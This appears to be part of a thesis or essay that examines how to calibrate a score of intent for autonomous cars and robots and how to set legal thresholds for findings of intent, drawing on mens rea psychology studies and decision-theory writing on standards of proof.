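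The invented example treats all scores of 0.75 or more alike, although 0.76 and 1 may be very different evidence. A higher score may not even be stronger evidence. Kaplow notes that a measurement tracks the strength of evidence only if the likelihood ratio rises with it, which could fail to happen here. A car with a software fault that made it accelerate constantly might score close to 1, while a harm-seeking car that avoided obvious traffic violations might score 0.8. If such faults were common enough, a score of 0.8 would be stronger evidence of intent than a score near 1.

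A high quotient is easier to explain innocently when scope of agency is low, so calibration would need a likelihood ratio for each combination of quotient and agency. Unlike a fixed agency threshold, this would allow for cases like Devin's weak chemical, where the evidence of intent is strong despite low agency.

Small errors in the rates at which innocent agents score high can greatly change the probability of intent. Suppose an investigator tests 100 cautious agents and none scores above 0.75. Even if the true rate were 3 per cent, this would happen about one time in twenty. In group A, a rate of 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent would produce 42 high scores from cautious agents instead of 14. The probability of intent after a high score would fall from 52 to 43 per cent, so intent would no longer be more likely than not.

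### The car that misreads speed signs

Calibration cannot distinguish between two agents that behave the same way for different reasons. Cano Córdoba describes a car whose faulty vision makes it read 30 on speed signs as 80, so it accelerates to 80 km/h wherever the limit is 30. Under the method, it may show evidence of intentional speeding in those areas. Inspecting its beliefs would show that it was only trying to go as fast as the limit allowed.

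Cano Córdoba accepts that this is an inherent limitation of a method that does not model beliefs, but argues that the result is still useful. Cano Córdoba calls the fault "functionally equivalent" to intentional speeding because the car speeds systematically, and other road users face the same behaviour as they would from a car that speeds on purpose.

If the faulty car and a deliberately speeding car behave identically in every situation that the investigator examines, the evidence is equally probable under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and only base rates can favour one over the other. Vision faults are presumably much more common than cars designed to speed only where the limit is 30, so the fault would be the better guess.

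The equivalence may also disappear when the investigator examines more situations. The faulty car would slow down if it learned the limit from a digital map or a painted road marking it could read correctly, whereas a car that aimed to speed would not. Judson and colleagues used the same kind of test when they altered the turn signal.

The argument from functional equivalence fails for blame. Suppose the car kills someone while doing 80 in a 30 zone. A human driver who misread the sign might be negligent, but she would not have set out to break the limit. Similarly, a maker that never tested the car on 30 signs may have been negligent, and one that found the fault and sold the car anyway may have been reckless. Either would be serious, but neither is the same as building a car to speed. Cano Córdoba wants to separate intentional from negligent harm partly so that makers can answer for them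 differently, and treating the fault as intent would defeat that purpose.

Cano Córdoba could reply that the method claims only to find *evidence* of intentional behaviour, not to establish what the agent intended. This describes the score fairly, but it does not help someone who has to decide on a penalty, because the penalty would depend on whether the evidence was right.

The argument works much better for prevention. A regulator deciding whether to take the car off the road needs to know that it will drive at 80 past schools where the limit is 30. The car's reasons for speeding don't change the danger to people crossing the road, and people could die while the regulator waits to discover them.

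A car that speeds because it misreads signs and a car that aims to speed behave the same way, which is a good reason to stop either one. But engineers need to know the cause of the speeding to repair it. Retraining the vision system would fix the car that misreads signs, but a car that aimed to speed would read the limit correctly and break it anyway. The cars also pose different risks elsewhere, since the faulty one might misread other numbers and the deliberate one might look for other opportunities to speed.

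### Where labelled cases could come from

To calibrate the score, someone would need a large set of agents labelled by whether they intended harm. The labels would have to come from something other than the score, or the calibration would be circular.

The simplest source of labelled examples is agents that researchers build themselves, as Cano Córdoba did with the car programmed to hit the pedestrian. The labels are reliable because the researchers choose each agent's aim, but they also choose how it pursues that aim. If they build obvious attackers and very careful innocent agents, the score will separate the two easily, and the estimated likelihood ratio will be far too high for agents in the real world. Including clumsy attackers, agents with several goals and agents with faulty vision would make the test harder and more realistic. Even then, the test would not measure how common each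 kind of agent is outside the laboratory.

Court verdicts are another possible source of labels, at least for human drivers. But a verdict is an inference from partial evidence, and an acquittal may mean only that the prosecution could not prove its case. Minissale and Bergman Blix (2025) also point out in *Beyond a reasonable doubt* that jurisdictions define intent differently. Civil-law systems, for example, distinguish *dolus directus*, in which the defendant desires the outcome, from other forms of *dolus* (intent). Convictions from several countries could therefore mix drivers who aimed at someone with drivers who did not.

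Researchers can also try to create a state of mind in volunteers. They then know which state they tried to produce, so they don't have to guess it from behaviour. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, by Jones, Montague and Yaffe, describes an experiment that put people into knowing or reckless states while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Using a machine-learning algorithm, the researchers found that the two brain states differed. But the experiment covered only knowledge and recklessness, so it supplies no examples of people who acted in order to cause harm.

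Finally, human observers could provide the labels, as in the validation that Cano Córdoba proposes but leaves outside the scope of the thesis. The value of these labels would depend on how well people can judge intentions, which psychologists and legal scholars have tested in several experiments.

### How reliably people sort the grades of fault

Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested whether ordinary people could apply the four fault grades of the *Model Penal Code*. They wrote 30 short stories in which a man called John causes harm, such as dropping planks on a trail where two cyclists then crash. Each story had five versions, one for each fault grade and one in which John was blameless. The versions differed only in a middle sentence that described his state of mind. In the reckless version of the planks story, John knows there is a substantial risk that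 cyclists will hit the planks but leaves them there because he wants to start his carpentry.

In the sorting experiment, 201 people each read one version of every story, with the legal definitions in front of them, and chose the grade that fitted best. Guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time.

| John's state of mind | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% |
| Knowledge | 50% |
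| Recklessness | 40% |
| Negligence | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

People were fairly good at recognising purpose, but they missed it more than a fifth of the time, usually by choosing knowledge instead. The task was easy because readers were told that John "wants to" or "intends" to cause the harm. Real jurors aren't told this, and someone watching a car wouldn't be either. Nine criminal law professors who checked the stories before the experiments chose the grade each story was meant to show 84 per cent of the time, so some of the errors may have come from the stories.

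In a separate experiment, 196 people read the stories without the definitions and rated how much punishment John deserved. They punished purposeful harm most and blameless accidents least, as the Code assumes, but gave knowing and reckless harm about the same punishment. The law can treat these two very differently. Shen and colleagues note that in Colorado at the time, a knowing killing carried 16 to 48 years in prison and a reckless one 2 to 6 years, with probation also possible.

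Some of the confusion came from the wording. In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) reported three more experiments with 1,613 people. They first simplified the definitions. For instance, they removed "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness, because someone who acts knowingly also disregards a risk. Correct answers rose from 40 to 47 per cent for recklessness and from 48 to 63 per cent for negligence, but fell from 88 to 78 per cent for blameless accidents.

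The researchers then rewrote the descriptions of John's recklessness to make the risk sound smaller. When "realizes it is very likely" became "realizes there is some risk", correct answers for that description rose from 42 to 70 per cent. Across all the reckless descriptions, the best result was 59 per cent correct, on nine stories the researchers had chosen partly because people found them easier to sort. In about 70 per cent of the remaining mistakes, people mistook recklessness for knowledge. Better sorting did not change the punishments, which suggests that people see little moral difference between knowing and reckless harm even when they can tell them apart.

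The most worrying result for calibrating a score of intent comes from a 2012 study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley, which Ginther and colleagues report. Participants read about an employer whose worker was electrocuted during an emergency repair, and the researchers varied how likely the employer thought an injury was. Even when the employer put the risk at 3 per cent, 35 per cent of participants said he had acted intentionally.

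In these sorting experiments, readers learned John's state of mind directly. In *Decoding Guilty Minds*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) had readers infer it from circumstances. They wrote stories about nine offences that each depended on whether John knew a particular fact, such as that a bag he was carrying across a border contained drugs. In one version he looks inside the bag. In another, his uncle, who associates with drug dealers, pays him $100 to carry it and says with a wink that it is "just coffee".

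When the evidence showed plainly that John knew, 81 per cent of people said so. When it suggested only that he was aware of a risk, 40 per cent chose recklessness, 30 per cent negligence and 28 per cent knowledge. The researchers had deliberately made these stories ambiguous, so not all the other answers were mistakes. When the evidence fitted negligence best, 53 per cent chose it, and the rest were much more likely to choose a more serious grade than to call John blameless.

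These results let us treat a person's judgement as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. People answered "knowing" 81 per cent of the time when John plainly knew and 3 per cent of the time when he was blameless, a ratio of 27. The ratio between plain knowledge and awareness of a risk was only about 3. Like the quotient in the invented example, people's judgements were much better at separating the guilty from the blameless than at separating neighbouring grades of fault. However, the experiment tested knowledge of facts, not whether John had aimed to cause harm.

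Mistakes like these could badly distort a calibration. Suppose people labelling the agents in group A correctly identify 78 per cent of the harm-seeking ones, the success rate for purpose in *Sorting Guilty Minds*. Suppose they also label 35 per cent of the reckless agents as intentional, as participants did with the employer, and make no mistakes about the cautious ones. If their mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the apparent base rate of intent will be 13 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

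For agents with high scores, the mistakes nearly cancel out. The calibration would give a 54 per cent probability of intent when the true figure is 52 per cent, so it would look accurate. For agents scoring below 0.75, it would give about 10 per cent when the true figure is 1.6 per cent, overstating the probability about sixfold.

Real juries might do better or worse than these participants, who worked alone and online, because jurors hear much more evidence and discuss it with each other. But the experiments show that a single person's label should not count as the truth, especially where the alternative to intent is recklessness.

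### How bad outcomes change judgements of intent

People's judgements of intent can also depend on the outcome. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about side effects that an agent foresaw but was not trying to bring about. According to the summary in *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), people judged side effects to be intentional when they harmed the environment, but not when they helped it.

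This finding may reflect how people use the word "intentional" rather than poor reasoning. They may apply it to any harm that someone knowingly accepts, which would cover both knowledge and purpose under the *Model Penal Code*. The difference between knowledge and purpose still matters for calibration. If researchers ask whether a car hit someone "intentionally", some people may answer yes because the car accepted the risk. Asking whether the car acted in order to hit the person would come closer to what the quotient is supposed to detect.

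Legal training may not remove the influence of outcomes. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects* (2017), Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde reported a survey of 32 professional judges in France, who read about an action with a bad side effect. The judges considered the action more intentional when the side effect was very bad than when it was only somewhat bad. *Not as Bad as Painted*, a later paper, calls this the "severity effect" and explains that it could be a problem for courts because legal findings of intent are supposed to depend on the agent's state of mind. Because the sample was small, the survey is better evidence that the effect can occur in judges than of how large it is.

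Severity also affects judgements of carelessness. According to Kupfer et al., Kneer and Machery found in 2019 that people inferred the agent was more negligent when the harm was severe, and that they wanted heavier penalties for severe harm even after the researchers controlled for that inference. Only the inference about negligence would corrupt a label for the agent's state of mind, because someone may reasonably think a fatal collision deserves a heavier penalty than a minor one without believing the driver was more careless.

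People may be more likely to label a collision intentional when the injury is more severe, even though the intention quotient does not depend on severity. If so, researchers who calibrate the quotient on fatal collisions will get a higher probability of intent for each score than researchers who use minor collisions. Researchers could reduce this problem by showing people a recording that stops before the impact and asking what the car was trying to do.

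## Setting the threshold for a finding of intent

Cano Córdoba and colleagues gave no reason for setting their upper threshold at 0.75. Justifying a threshold means deciding how probable intent must be before a tribunal may find it, and then working out which scores indicate that probability. The required probability could depend on how much harm mistaken verdicts do, how the threshold changes people's behaviour, what happens to the agent after the verdict, or what the people affected can agree on.

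### Weighing the cost of each error

In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed that a jury should convict when acquitting the defendant would have the higher expected cost. Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, describes the calculation, which also works for a finding of intent. It needs three numbers:

- p, the probability that the agent intended the harm
- F, the cost of a false finding
- M, the cost of a missed finding

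Finding intent is a mistake only if the agent did not intend the harm, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Declining to find intent is a mistake only if the agent did intend the harm, so its expected cost is p × M. The tribunal should find intent when that has the lower expected cost:

(1 − p) × F < p × M

F < p × (F + M)

p > F / (F + M)

If a false finding of intent is as bad as a missed one, the required probability of intent is 0.5, which is the usual reading of the civil standard. If a false finding is ten times as bad, the required probability is 10/11, or about 0.91.

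The ten-to-one figure comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Matthew Hale put the number at five and John Fortescue at twenty, according to Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019) in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* reports that Voltaire suggested two and Benjamin Franklin a hundred, but warns against taking such ratios too literally.

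The table treats each writer's number as a measure of how many times worse a false finding is than a missed one. The last two columns show how strong the evidence would have to be, as a likelihood ratio, if 5 or 50 per cent of agents intended harm.

| | Cost ratio | Required probability | Likelihood ratio needed (5% base rate) | Likelihood ratio needed (50% base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltaire | 2 | 0.67 | 38 | 2 |
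| Hale | 5 | 0.83 | 95 | 5 |
| Blackstone | 10 | 0.91 | 190 | 10 |
| Fortescue | 20 | 0.95 | 380 | 20 |
| Franklin | 100 | 0.99 | 1,900 | 100 |

With a 5 per cent base rate, the odds of intent start at 1 to 19. Blackstone's ratio requires odds of 10 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the starting odds by 190. A high score in the invented test had a likelihood ratio of about 21 at that base rate, which is too low to meet even Voltaire's ratio. At a 50 per cent base rate, its likelihood ratio was about 13, which is enough to meet Blackstone's ratio but not Fortescue's.

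A test with a likelihood ratio of 190 would be hard to build. If it gave high scores to 70 per cent of harm-seeking agents, it could give them to no more than about 0.4 per cent of other agents. To be reasonably confident of such a low rate, researchers would have to test more than 800 agents without the intent and get no high scores. Other kinds of evidence may be easier to find. Suppose investigators find an email in which an engineer discusses staging crashes, and such an email is ten times as likely if the car was harm-seeking. If the email and the score are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 210.

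Kaplan's rule gives the lowest expected loss for any set of cases, as long as the probabilities and losses are right. It also makes people state how bad they think each mistake is, which they don't have to do when they simply pick a figure like 0.75. The losses are hard to determine. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that the rule doesn't depend on utilitarianism, but it does require people to put numbers on outcomes and compare losses to different people. For a collision, someone would have to weigh the damage to a falsely accused developer against the harm to pedestrians if a dangerous program escaped detection.

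People's own values may not settle where to set the threshold. *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals* (Connolly, 1987) compares two ways of finding out what jurors mean by reasonable doubt. One is to ask how certain they would have to be to convict. The other is to ask how good or bad it would be to convict or acquit a guilty person, and to convict or acquit an innocent one, then calculate the required certainty from their answers. The two methods give very different thresholds, which Connolly attributes to people being unclear about which mistake is worse.

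Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, notes that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions. If both harms grow tenfold, the required probability doesn't change, so high stakes alone are not a reason for a tribunal to demand more certainty.

For driverless cars, a missed finding could be the worse mistake, because a program that aims at pedestrians might keep running in thousands of vehicles. If a missed finding were four times as bad as a false one, the required probability would be only 0.2. The tribunal would then have to declare that a car intended harm even when it probably didn't. A sensible response would be to set separate thresholds for stopping the cars and for finding intent, so that the cars could be stopped without a finding.

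### Why costs don't determine the number of errors

DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that a threshold of 0.91 can produce any ratio of missed findings to false ones, although many people expect it to produce ten to one. The ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent.

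Suppose a tribunal judges 1,000 agents and its probabilities are accurate. For 500 of them the probability of intent is 0.92, and for the other 500 it is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.91, the tribunal finds against the first group and clears the second. It makes 40 false findings, because 8 per cent of the first group did not intend harm, and 5 missed findings, because 1 per cent of the second group did. That is eight false findings for every missed one, nearly the reverse of Blackstone's ratio.

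If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.90 instead, the same threshold would produce 5 false findings and 450 missed ones, or 90 missed findings for every false one.

The threshold is still right in the first example if a false finding is ten times as bad as a missed one. If each missed finding counts as 1 and each false one as 10, the 40 false findings and 5 missed ones add up to 405. The tribunal could achieve Blackstone's ratio by clearing 230 randomly chosen agents from those with a 0.92 probability of intent. It could then expect about 22 false findings and 217 missed ones, but the total would rise to about 433. DeKay concludes that using a probability as a threshold is sound and that the problem is aiming for a particular ratio of errors.

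Blackstone's ratio describes the trade-off exactly at the threshold. Of 11 agents who each have a 10/11 probability of having intended the harm, one can expect 10 to have intended it and 1 not to have. Clearing them all frees ten guilty agents to spare one innocent agent, which is the worst trade-off that someone who accepts the ratio should be willing to make. The ratio doesn't describe how many agents are far above or below the threshold, and they can account for most of the errors.

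A court that did aim for a ratio would also struggle to check its results. Laudan (2015), in *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, observes that almost nobody tries to measure how often guilty people are acquitted. This is partly because the rule against double jeopardy prevents courts from investigating whether an acquittal was correct.

Laudan would replace Blackstone's ratio with a comparison of two risks. In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008), he compares an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with the risk of becoming the victim of someone a court has falsely acquitted. For cars, this would mean comparing a careful developer's risk of a false finding with a pedestrian's risk of being hit by a car whose program an earlier tribunal had wrongly cleared. The comparison is useful because it counts the people whom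 missed findings endanger. But it still requires a judgement about how bad each outcome is, and the second risk depends on the rate of false acquittals, which nobody measures.

Laudan also argues that the criminal standard lets too many guilty people go free. Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan's Error*, finds this hard to reconcile with Laudan's other complaint, that "beyond a reasonable doubt" is too vague and subjective to be a real standard. If nobody can say how much evidence the phrase requires, it is hard to show that it requires too much. An explicit threshold on a score would at least avoid this problem, because people could move it and see how the verdicts changed.

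### How the threshold changes what developers build

Kaplan's rule takes the cases before the tribunal as given, but the threshold can affect which cases arise. Kaplow argues that courts should set the threshold by its effects on behaviour. The prospect of a penalty deters people from doing harm, but the risk of being penalised by mistake can also discourage useful activities, an effect he calls chilling. For instance, doctors who fear malpractice claims may avoid high-risk patients.

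In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2012), Kaplow models a population in which some people can do something harmful and others can do something harmless that could be mistaken for it. The government first sets the threshold, the penalty and the level of enforcement. People then decide whether to act, and some of those who act come before a tribunal, which imposes the penalty if the evidence exceeds the threshold. Since evidence is usually stronger against people who did something harmful, they are more likely to be penalised.

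If every case reaches the tribunal, a person who cares only about money will go ahead when

benefit > probability of a finding × penalty

A delivery robot designed for crowded markets has to pass close to people, so it may get a high intention quotient for hitting them even though its developer wants nobody hurt. If the developer expects a profit of £1 million and faces a 10 per cent chance of a £15 million penalty, the expected penalty is £1.5 million and the developer will drop the design. If a higher threshold reduces the chance to 5 per cent, the expected penalty falls to £750,000 and the developer will build the robot.

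Suppose 1,000 developers have harmless designs and a smaller number want to build robots that stage collisions for insurance money. The developers' expected profits vary, so some are more easily put off than others. A tribunal investigates every design they launch.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless designs launched | 100 | 800 |
| Chance of a finding against each | 10% | 5% |
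| False findings | 10 | 40 |
| Harmful designs launched | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of a finding against each | 80% | 70% |
| Correct findings | 16 | 21 |
| Probability that a finding is correct | 62% | 34% |

Raising the threshold makes each harmless developer less likely to be wrongly found to have intended harm, but it produces four times as many false findings because many more harmless developers launch their designs. It also makes each finding less likely to be correct, despite the stronger evidence behind it, because the base rate of harmful designs among those launched falls from 17 to about 4 per cent. Kaplow proves that both effects are possible in general.

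Under the civil standard, only the findings at the lower threshold would be acceptable on average. Yet the higher threshold may be better for the public, because it allows 700 more harmless robots and 10 more harmful ones. If each harmless robot is worth £1 million to society and each harmful one does £20 million of damage, the public gains £700 million and loses £200 million. If each harmful robot instead does £100 million of damage, the loss is £1 billion and the lower threshold is better.

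In Kaplow's model, the best threshold is the point at which lowering it slightly would do as much good by deterring harmful acts as it would do harm by chilling benign ones. Finding that point requires knowing how many people are close to changing their minds, how much harm the deterred acts would have done, and how valuable the chilled acts would have been. A tribunal applying the civil standard considers only how likely it is that the person in front of it did something harmful.

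Some economists have nevertheless defended the civil standard because of its effect on incentives. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard may give people the greatest incentive to behave well, even if it does not minimise mistakes. It suggests that the higher standard in civil-law countries gives up some of that incentive in order to avoid judicial error. Kaplow replies that earlier models of this kind left out harmless activities. They assumed people choose only whether to do something harmful, so false findings did damage only by weakening deterrence.

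False findings weaken deterrence because people compare what happens if they behave well with what happens if they don't. If a developer faces an 80 per cent chance of a penalty for a harmful design and a 10 per cent chance for a harmless one, choosing the harmless design reduces the chance by 70 percentage points. Raising the rate of false findings by 10 points would shrink this difference to 60 points, and so would raising the rate of missed findings by 10 points. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, describe this as the standard prediction of economic theory. So even someone who cares only about deterrence has a reason not to set the threshold very low.

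Kaplow also finds it generally better to raise the penalty and the threshold together. Suppose a £10 million penalty comes with an 80 per cent chance of a finding against a harmful design and a 10 per cent chance for a harmless one. The expected penalties are £8 million and £1 million. If a higher threshold cuts the chances to 40 and 2 per cent, doubling the penalty keeps the expected penalty for a harmful design at £8 million but reduces it for a harmless design to £400,000. Deterrence is unchanged, and fewer developers abandon useful robots. However, a small company may be unable to pay the larger penalty, and the few developers penalised by mistake would suffer a greater injustice.

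The right threshold also depends on how cases reach the tribunal. Kaplow distinguishes monitoring, such as a police patrol that watches everyone, from investigation, which begins only after someone has done harm. Under investigation, deterring harmful acts also reduces the number of inquiries in which innocent people could be penalised, which is a reason for a lower threshold. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' method resembles investigation because it begins with a collision. But Kaplow is thinking of cases such as car theft, where a crime has clearly occurred and the question is who did it. After a collision, the car's identity may be obvious and the question is whether it intended to collide. A robot with no harmful intent can therefore trigger an investigation of itself by having an accident, and its developer would have to take that into account.

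The strongest argument for Kaplow's approach is that preventing harm is a large part of the law's purpose. A threshold that minimised mistakes in court but drove useful robots off the market, or did nothing to stop dangerous ones, would be a poor choice. One practical problem is that nobody knows how many developers would change their designs. Developers might exaggerate the number to get a higher threshold, and regulators would have little evidence to contradict them.

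The tribunal should also announce a finding of intent only if it believes the finding is probably true. In the example with the higher threshold, two-thirds of the developers it found against had built harmless robots, so a finding that a robot was trying to hurt people would usually be false, however good the policy's effects. The state could avoid this by charging a fee for high-scoring designs without saying anything about intent. If the tribunal does announce findings of intent, effects on conduct can be a reason to raise the required probability above 0.5 but not to lower it below that.

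### Matching the threshold to what the verdict does

A tribunal could require more evidence to imprison someone than to order an inspection. Kaplan's rule is part of the reason, because how much harm a mistake does depends on what happens after the verdict. Some philosophers also think that harming someone requires a stronger justification than helping them, even before anyone weighs the consequences.

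Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, argues that we need much better evidence to blame people than to praise them. He imagines that neuroscientists force an implant into the brain of a man called Skip. The implant may randomly take over his decision-making and cause him to do something terrible. Skip then commits a murder, and nobody, including Skip, can tell whether the implant caused him to do it. Vilhauer thinks it would be wrong to make Skip suffer for the murder even if it were 99 per cent likely that the implant had not operated.

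In a parallel case, an implant may have caused a man called Pip to save someone from a shark. Vilhauer thinks we could justifiably praise Pip even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that he had acted on his own. Praise would benefit Pip and, in this case, hurt nobody.

Vilhauer is saying that a probability can be high enough for one action and too low for another, not that people should believe different things about Skip and Pip given the same evidence. A slight chance of rain is a good enough reason to take an umbrella, but not to refuse to help build a well for a village suffering from drought.

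Skip's case is about whether he acted freely, not whether he intended the murder. But Vilhauer holds that every claim used to justify blame has to meet the higher standard, which would include claims about intent. His argument covers only completely harmless praise and seriously harmful blame, such as violent punishment or imprisonment in brutal conditions. He suggests that between these extremes, the standard rises with the amount of harm, but he doesn't work out how quickly. A fine or a public reprimand would presumably require less certainty than prison.

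Vilhauer accepts that his argument implies serious blame is never justified. He thinks that anyone who finds the debate about free will worth having must admit reasonable doubt about whether people ever act freely. Someone who thinks that some murderers deserve serious blame could therefore doubt the principle. Or they could accept it for ordinary factual doubts, such as whether the implant operated, but not for philosophical doubts that apply equally to everyone.

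Other moral duties may require much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction does. Suppose a company suspects, but isn't sure, that it has contributed to severe poverty in another country. One argument in the ethics of global poverty is that the company should do something to help on that suspicion alone. If the suspicion is wrong, the company has spent money helping people in desperate need. That is morally much less serious than wrongly convicting someone, so requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would be far too demanding.

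Similarly, a carmaker that suspected its software of aiming at pedestrians should start testing the software, and perhaps help the injured, long before anyone could prove intent in court. Accepting this duty would not mean admitting that the suspicion was true.

A regulator deciding whether to suspend the software could reason as a doctor does about treatment, considering how dangerous the illness is, how much the treatment would help and what its side effects are. Kaplow points out that it would be odd for doctors to operate whenever an illness was more likely than not, or to say that leaving ten sick patients untreated was better than operating on one healthy patient. He thinks the comparison is fairly close when a legal decision controls future conduct. A 20 per cent chance that a program is hunting pedestrians could easily justify suspending it for a month, and the regulator wouldn't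 have to announce that the program intended anything.

The weakness of this approach is that tribunals can't fully control the consequences of their verdicts. A regulator might use a low threshold to justify an inspection, and newspapers might then report that a car had tried to kill someone. Investors and customers could punish the developer as though a criminal court had convicted it. Tribunals can reduce this risk by reserving the word "intent" for findings that meet a high standard and using plainer descriptions, such as "unsafe near pedestrians", for orders that need less evidence.

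### Whether the standard should vary from case to case

If the required probability depends on how harmful a mistake would be, it seems that every case should have its own standard. Erik Lillquist defended variable standards in a 2002 article on decision theory and reasonable doubt. Wrongly acquitting a man who will kill again is worse than wrongly acquitting one who won't, and a mistaken life sentence is worse than a mistaken fine. A jury that adjusts its standard to these differences may make less harmful mistakes than one that applies the same standard to every case.

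As Dei Vecchi explains, Laudan wants the law to set an objective standard beforehand for each type of case, rather than leave the decision to individual judges and jurors. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which DeKay quotes, the US Supreme Court similarly held that the parties must know from the outset how a proceeding will allocate the risk of error. Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that the circumstances of individual cases matter.

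A fixed standard also protects unpopular defendants. DeKay, drawing on Kaplan, describes an extreme case in which jurors would rather convict a defendant than acquit him, even if he were innocent. Under the error-cost rule, no amount of evidence would lead them to acquit. Jurors who set their own standards could act on such a preference without telling anyone. With a fixed standard, they would at least have to misjudge or misreport the evidence to do so.

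Standards fixed in advance can still differ between groups, and Laudan later proposed a lower one for "serial felons". Courts would convict them on "clear and convincing evidence", which he put at around 70 per cent. He argued that serial felons are likely to commit further serious crimes if they go free.

Koppl objects that a criminal record would then help the prosecution in two ways, by making guilt seem more probable and by reducing the probability required to convict. Suppose that, from the record alone, jurors think the defendant is 80 per cent likely to be guilty. Under a 70 per cent standard, they should convict unless the other evidence has a likelihood ratio below 0.58, so they could convict him even if that evidence favoured innocence on balance. Under a 90 per cent standard, the other evidence would need a likelihood ratio of at least 2.25 for them to convict.

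The record bears on both the probability of guilt and the harm an acquittal could do, so using it in both ways is not a mathematical mistake. But Koppl expects that if past offenders become easier to convict, the police will have more reason to blame them for unsolved crimes, and more of the people in court will be innocent. Similarly, if a carmaker's earlier software had failed a test of intent, lawyers could have an incentive to bring weak claims against the company. An investigator who assumed that the base rate was unchanged would then overestimate the probability of intent.

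The best arguments for varying the standard rely on differences that a legislature can describe beforehand, such as whether the penalty is prison or a fine. The strongest objections are to changing the standard based on who the defendant is. A method for judging autonomous agents could therefore set separate thresholds for criminal penalties, damages and recalls, and apply each equally to every developer.

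### Agreeing on the threshold in advance

Cano Córdoba recommends that all stakeholders ideally agree on the thresholds beforehand. For a collision, these would include developers, passengers, insurers, regulators and pedestrians.

The most persuasive part of this recommendation is that everyone commit to a threshold before seeing the score. In the two-state example, the verdict depended on whether the agency threshold was 0.5 or 0.4. Either might look reasonable on its own, so an investigator who already knew the scores could choose 0.5 to protect the developer or 0.4 to find intent.

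The parties would also have to agree on the comparison set and on when the sequence of events begins. Otherwise a developer could accept the thresholds and then argue about how to calculate the scores.

People can agree on a bad threshold. Developers have lawyers and a clear financial interest in a high threshold, while the pedestrians their cars will hit don't yet know that they will be hit. An agreement between developers and insurers could leave pedestrians bearing most of the harm from missed findings. Someone would have to represent the pedestrians, and the parties would still need reasons for preferring one number to another. The obvious ones to discuss are the consequences of errors and the threshold's effects on conduct.

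Developers could also design their cars around a published threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, a developer might adjust a car until it scores 0.74 in the standard tests. This would be welcome if the car became safer, but not if it only behaved well in the situations investigators were known to test. The parties could reduce this problem by publishing the thresholds but keeping some test scenarios secret.

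### What people mean by "beyond a reasonable doubt"

People could agree to use the criminal standard and still disagree about how much evidence it requires. According to *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, American legal standards are always expressed in words rather than numbers, although they serve their purpose only if they mean the same thing to everyone who applies them.

Pi and colleagues report a survey that asked judges what probability "beyond a reasonable doubt" meant. The average answer was about 90 per cent, close to the figure implied by Blackstone's ratio. But the answers varied. One judge said 50 per cent, 14 said 80, 56 said 90, 31 said 95 and 21 said 100. Under the error-cost rule, a judge who chooses 80 per cent treats a false conviction as 4 times as bad as a false acquittal, and one who chooses 95 per cent treats it as 19 times as bad. A judge who applied a threshold of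 100 per cent could not convict on evidence that left any doubt.

Ordinary people vary even more in how much certainty they require. Pi and colleagues describe experiments in which mock jurors required anywhere from below 50 per cent to 100 per cent certainty, and the averages differed widely between studies.

Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested whether numbers would help by giving mock jurors the same case with different instructions about the standard of proof. The table, based on figures that Pi and colleagues reproduce, shows how often jurors decided for the plaintiff or prosecution.

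| Standard | Instructions in words | Instructions in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 31% | 66% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 38% | 52% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 43% | 31% |

A stricter standard should lead to fewer decisions for the plaintiff or prosecution. It did when jurors received the standard as a number, but when they received it in words, the percentages moved in the wrong direction. Those differences were not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the wording had no clear effect. Giving jurors both the words and the numbers did not solve the problem.

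The experiment shows that people respond to a number, but not that they apply it accurately. Jurors told to require 80 per cent certainty might convict at 72 per cent. Pi and colleagues suggest that if jurors erred by a consistent amount, courts could compensate by asking for a higher figure. A computer can compare a score with a cut-off accurately, but people still have difficulty choosing the right cut-off. If the stakeholders wrote "beyond a reasonable doubt" into their agreement and left an engineer to convert it into a number, the engineer's reading of the phrase could decide the verdict.

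### Making the choices in order

It is better to start with the consequences of the verdict and choose the score late in the process, because anyone who chooses the score first has to guess what it implies about everything else. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a city wants to decide when to fine the developers of delivery robots for intentional harm.

1. **Decide what the finding will do.** The city will use it to impose a fine and publish the reason. It will decide separately, with a lower threshold, whether to suspend a robot.
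2. **Compare the costs of the two mistakes.** After consulting developers and residents, the city decides that a false finding is four times as costly as a missed one. The required probability is 4/5, or 0.8.
3. **Consider how developers will respond.** Some would stop making useful robots that have to pass close to people. The city could raise the required probability and the fine together, but it learns that small developers couldn't pay a larger fine. It keeps both as they are and reviews them after two years.
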